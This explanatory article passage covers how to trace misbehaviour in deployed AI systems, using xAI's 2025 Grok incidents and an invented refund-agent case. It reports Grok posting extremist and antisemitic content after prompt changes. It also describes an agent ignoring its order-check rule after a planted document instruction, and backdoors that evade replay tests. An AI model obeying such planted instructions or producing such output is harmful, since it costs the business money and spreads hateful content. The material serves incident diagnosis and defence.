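xAI's chatbot Grok shows why both kinds are necessary. Altered instructions caused three public incidents in 2025. Chauvin and colleagues note that two were blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

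In February, Grok blocked sources critical of Musk and Trump. Users found the cause by reading a new line in its system prompt, but the prompt did not show who had added it. xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee's edit that, according to eWeek, code reviewers had missed. Nolan also quotes him as saying that Musk was not involved.

In May, Grok's reply bot kept bringing up "white genocide" after an unauthorised edit to its prompt. According to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces, the edit directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic and bypassed code review. xAI promised new checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. This implies that an employee was responsible, but xAI named nobody and gave no motive.

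Grok told one user that "some rogue employee" had changed its prompt. This adds no evidence to xAI's statement, because a chatbot's account of its own workings isn't a record of who edited its prompt. Grok could have been repeating what people were posting on X.

In the incident that looked most sinister, on 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler, and called itself "MechaHitler". Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, pointed to a recent addition to the public prompt, which told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. thezvi, in *No, Grok, No*, doubted that one such line could have caused the posts and considered further training the most likely cause. Musk wrote on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", partly blaming people who had manipulated it.

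xAI then gave a different explanation, reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code upstream of the bot had added a set of outdated instructions. xAI's engineers used ablation to find the lines responsible. The part of the statement that Willison (2025) reproduces lists three. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend politically correct people, and the others told it to reflect the tone of a post and to reply like a human. As a result, the bot echoed extremist posts in the threads it was answering.

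Outsiders had suspected a public line with a similar message because of the timing, though xAI's explanation doesn't rule out that this line contributed. Where the behaviour appeared was a better clue. thezvi noted that all reports so far concerned the public bot, while the private version of Grok seemed unaffected. This fits a fault in the bot's own code better than a change to a model that both versions shared.

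In all three cases, new text in the instructions produced politically charged answers. Nobody could have told from those answers that one edit had slipped past reviewers, another had bypassed review and a third had arrived with a software update. That information was in xAI's edit history, review records and deployment logs. An endpoint test would not have identified the source either, since it only detects that behaviour has changed. Outsiders still depend on xAI's word for all three explanations. If those explanations are accurate, the most alarming output came from the most ordinary cause, the software update.

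### Diagnosing the refund agent

The shop's engineers can go further because they have its records. The refund rate has risen from 4% to 9%, and they have noticed the agent ignoring its instruction to check orders. With the invented figures used earlier, the odds of an attack are 1 to 25, a probability of about 4%.

Investigators first preserve the evidence by suspending log deletion and copying the index, prompts, tool definitions, agent memory and access records to storage that the usual administrator accounts can't alter.

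Next the engineers limit what the agent can do. It keeps answering customers, but a person approves every refund. Reviewing 180 refunds a day at three minutes each takes nine hours. The engineers also pause index refreshes and writes to the agent's memory so that the system doesn't change while they study it.

They then replay 1,000 recorded requests from before the jump and 1,000 from after it, using a refund tool that moves no money. The other tools return the results recorded at the time. Each set runs once with the old components and once with the current ones. Here are invented results:

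| Requests | Refund rate, old components | Refund rate, current components |
|---|---|---|
| From before the jump | 4.1% | 8.8% |
| From after the jump | 4.3% | 9.0% |

Chance typically moves each figure by less than a percentage point. The rate depends on the components and hardly at all on the requests, so the agent has changed. If the later requests had produced 9% even with the old components, the engineers would have looked for a bad batch of kettles, fraudsters who share a wording, or a change in the courier's data, which the recorded results include.

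To find the component, they start with the current system and restore one old component at a time, replaying the 1,000 earlier requests after each swap:

| Component restored | Refund rate |
|---|---|
| None | 8.8% |
| Model | 8.9% |
| System prompt | 8.5% |
| Shop's filters | 8.8% |
| Tool definitions | 9.1% |
| Index | 4.2% |

The new index is therefore necessary for the fault. The engineers also put the new index into the old system. If the rate rises to about 9%, the index is enough to cause the fault by itself. If the rate stays at 4%, the index causes the fault only in combination with another new component.

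Suppose the last refresh changed 400 documents. Testing them one at a time could take 400 replays. The engineers can instead restore the old versions of half the documents, see whether the fault disappears, and keep halving the group that contains the cause. If one document is responsible, they find it in about nine rounds. The version manifests may shorten the search, because they show which documents the agent retrieved in conversations with the extra refunds but rarely in others.

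The search leads to a single document. To update the odds of an attack, the engineers use Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × Pr[finding | attack] / Pr[finding | routine change]

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio, and the vertical bar means "given". If attacks are 30 times as likely as routine changes to produce a failure that depends on one document, observing such a failure raises the odds of an attack from 1:25 to 30:25, which is a probability of about 55%.

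Suppose restoring the old model had instead brought a full recovery, and that a full recovery is only 0.05 times as likely after an attack as after a routine change. The odds of an attack would then fall to 0.05 to 25, a probability of about 0.2%.

Both ratios are invented, and a team with only a few past incidents can't measure its own. If stale policies often cause the team's failures, a failure that depends on one document might have a ratio of only 3, which would put the probability of an attack at about 11%.

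Engineers can also count the same evidence more than once. A document may be new, come from an unfamiliar source and lack an approval, all because a new supplier joined that week. If each of these findings has a ratio of 5, multiplying them gives 125 and an 83% probability of an attack. But if they always occur together, their combined ratio is still 5 and the probability is 17%.

A probability of 55% doesn't settle the case, so the engineers read the document. If it is the 2024 refund policy and the import log shows that a faulty refresh restored it, they can remove it and record a drift event. If it is a supplier's page with a new line telling agents to refund without checking the order, they call in security. The security team then has to find out whether the supplier wrote the line or someone broke into the supplier's site and, if there was a break-in, which other pages the intruder changed.

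### Limiting the agent before the cause is known

The shop required human approval when the probability of an attack was only 4%. This makes sense if

p × L > c

where p is the probability of an attack, L is the loss that the restriction would prevent if there is one, and c is the cost of the restriction. If staff cost $25 an hour, nine hours of approvals cost $225. If L is $100,000, a day of approvals is worthwhile at any probability above about 0.2%.

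Shutting the agent down is harder to justify. If that costs the shop $20,000 a day in lost sales, the probability has to exceed 20%. Human approval may also have already prevented most of the loss, which would lower L and raise the threshold.

At $45 each, 100 extra refunds a day cost the shop $4,500, whatever their cause. It should therefore keep the approvals until the refund rate is back to normal, even if it has ruled out an attack. The restriction also has to match the danger, so if the agent were disclosing customers' addresses, the engineers would have to remove its access to them.

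xAI's July incident shows the cost of waiting. The company noticed the bad responses on the morning of 8 July, but the update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. by its own figures. The bot therefore kept posting for at least three hours after xAI had noticed. xAI could have paused it without knowing which line was at fault.

The response to a new restriction can also be evidence. If suspicious refund requests stop within an hour of the first human review, someone may have noticed the change and adapted, which a stale document can't do. This signal is weak on its own, because honest customers may also give up when refunds become slower.

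### Where the method fails

Component swapping is least reliable when an attack arrives through the update channel. If someone has tampered with the new version of a model, restoring the old version stops the unusual behaviour, just as it would after a harmless update. The ratio of 0.05 is based on the assumption that such attacks are rare. If the shop applies that ratio without checking who published the new version, the shop will probably close the case as routine.

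Replays can also miss a hidden behaviour that appears only after a certain phrase, unless one of the recorded requests contains that phrase. For model updates, Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for unusually large or localised changes in the weights. This requires access to the weights, so customers of closed models have to rely on the provider.

Several causes can also act together. Suppose someone planted an instruction to grant refunds in the index months ago. The old model didn't follow it, but the new model does. Either removing the document or restoring the old model fixes the fault. An engineer who multiplied the two invented ratios would get odds of 1.5 to 25, or about a 6% probability of an attack, even though the shop has found the planted instruction. The calculation fails because the findings aren't independent. Ezell and colleagues treat incidents as the result of a chain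 of causes, so the explanation can include both a malicious page and a weak defence. The shop has to remove the instruction and find out who wrote it, whichever model it keeps.

Two causes can also hide each other. If a new prompt and an old policy document would each produce the extra refunds on its own, restoring any single component leaves the rate at about 9%, and the engineers may wrongly conclude that none of the components is at fault. They can detect this by restoring the earlier versions of all the components and then adding the new ones back one at a time. Testing every combination of five components would take 32 replays, or 32,000 requests.

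Some behaviour can't be replayed. The provider may have retired the old snapshot, and customers can't restore a provider's old filter. A web page the agent read may have changed since. Recorded tool results help only if the agent makes the same calls again. If the old version looks up an order that the new version never checked, the recording won't contain the result.

Rare failures are hard to reproduce even when every component is available. If a request triggers the fault 1% of the time, there is about a 37% chance that 100 replays will all miss it. The engineers then have only the records of who changed what. If those records are incomplete, the engineers should record the cause as unknown rather than as a model update, and keep the evidence.
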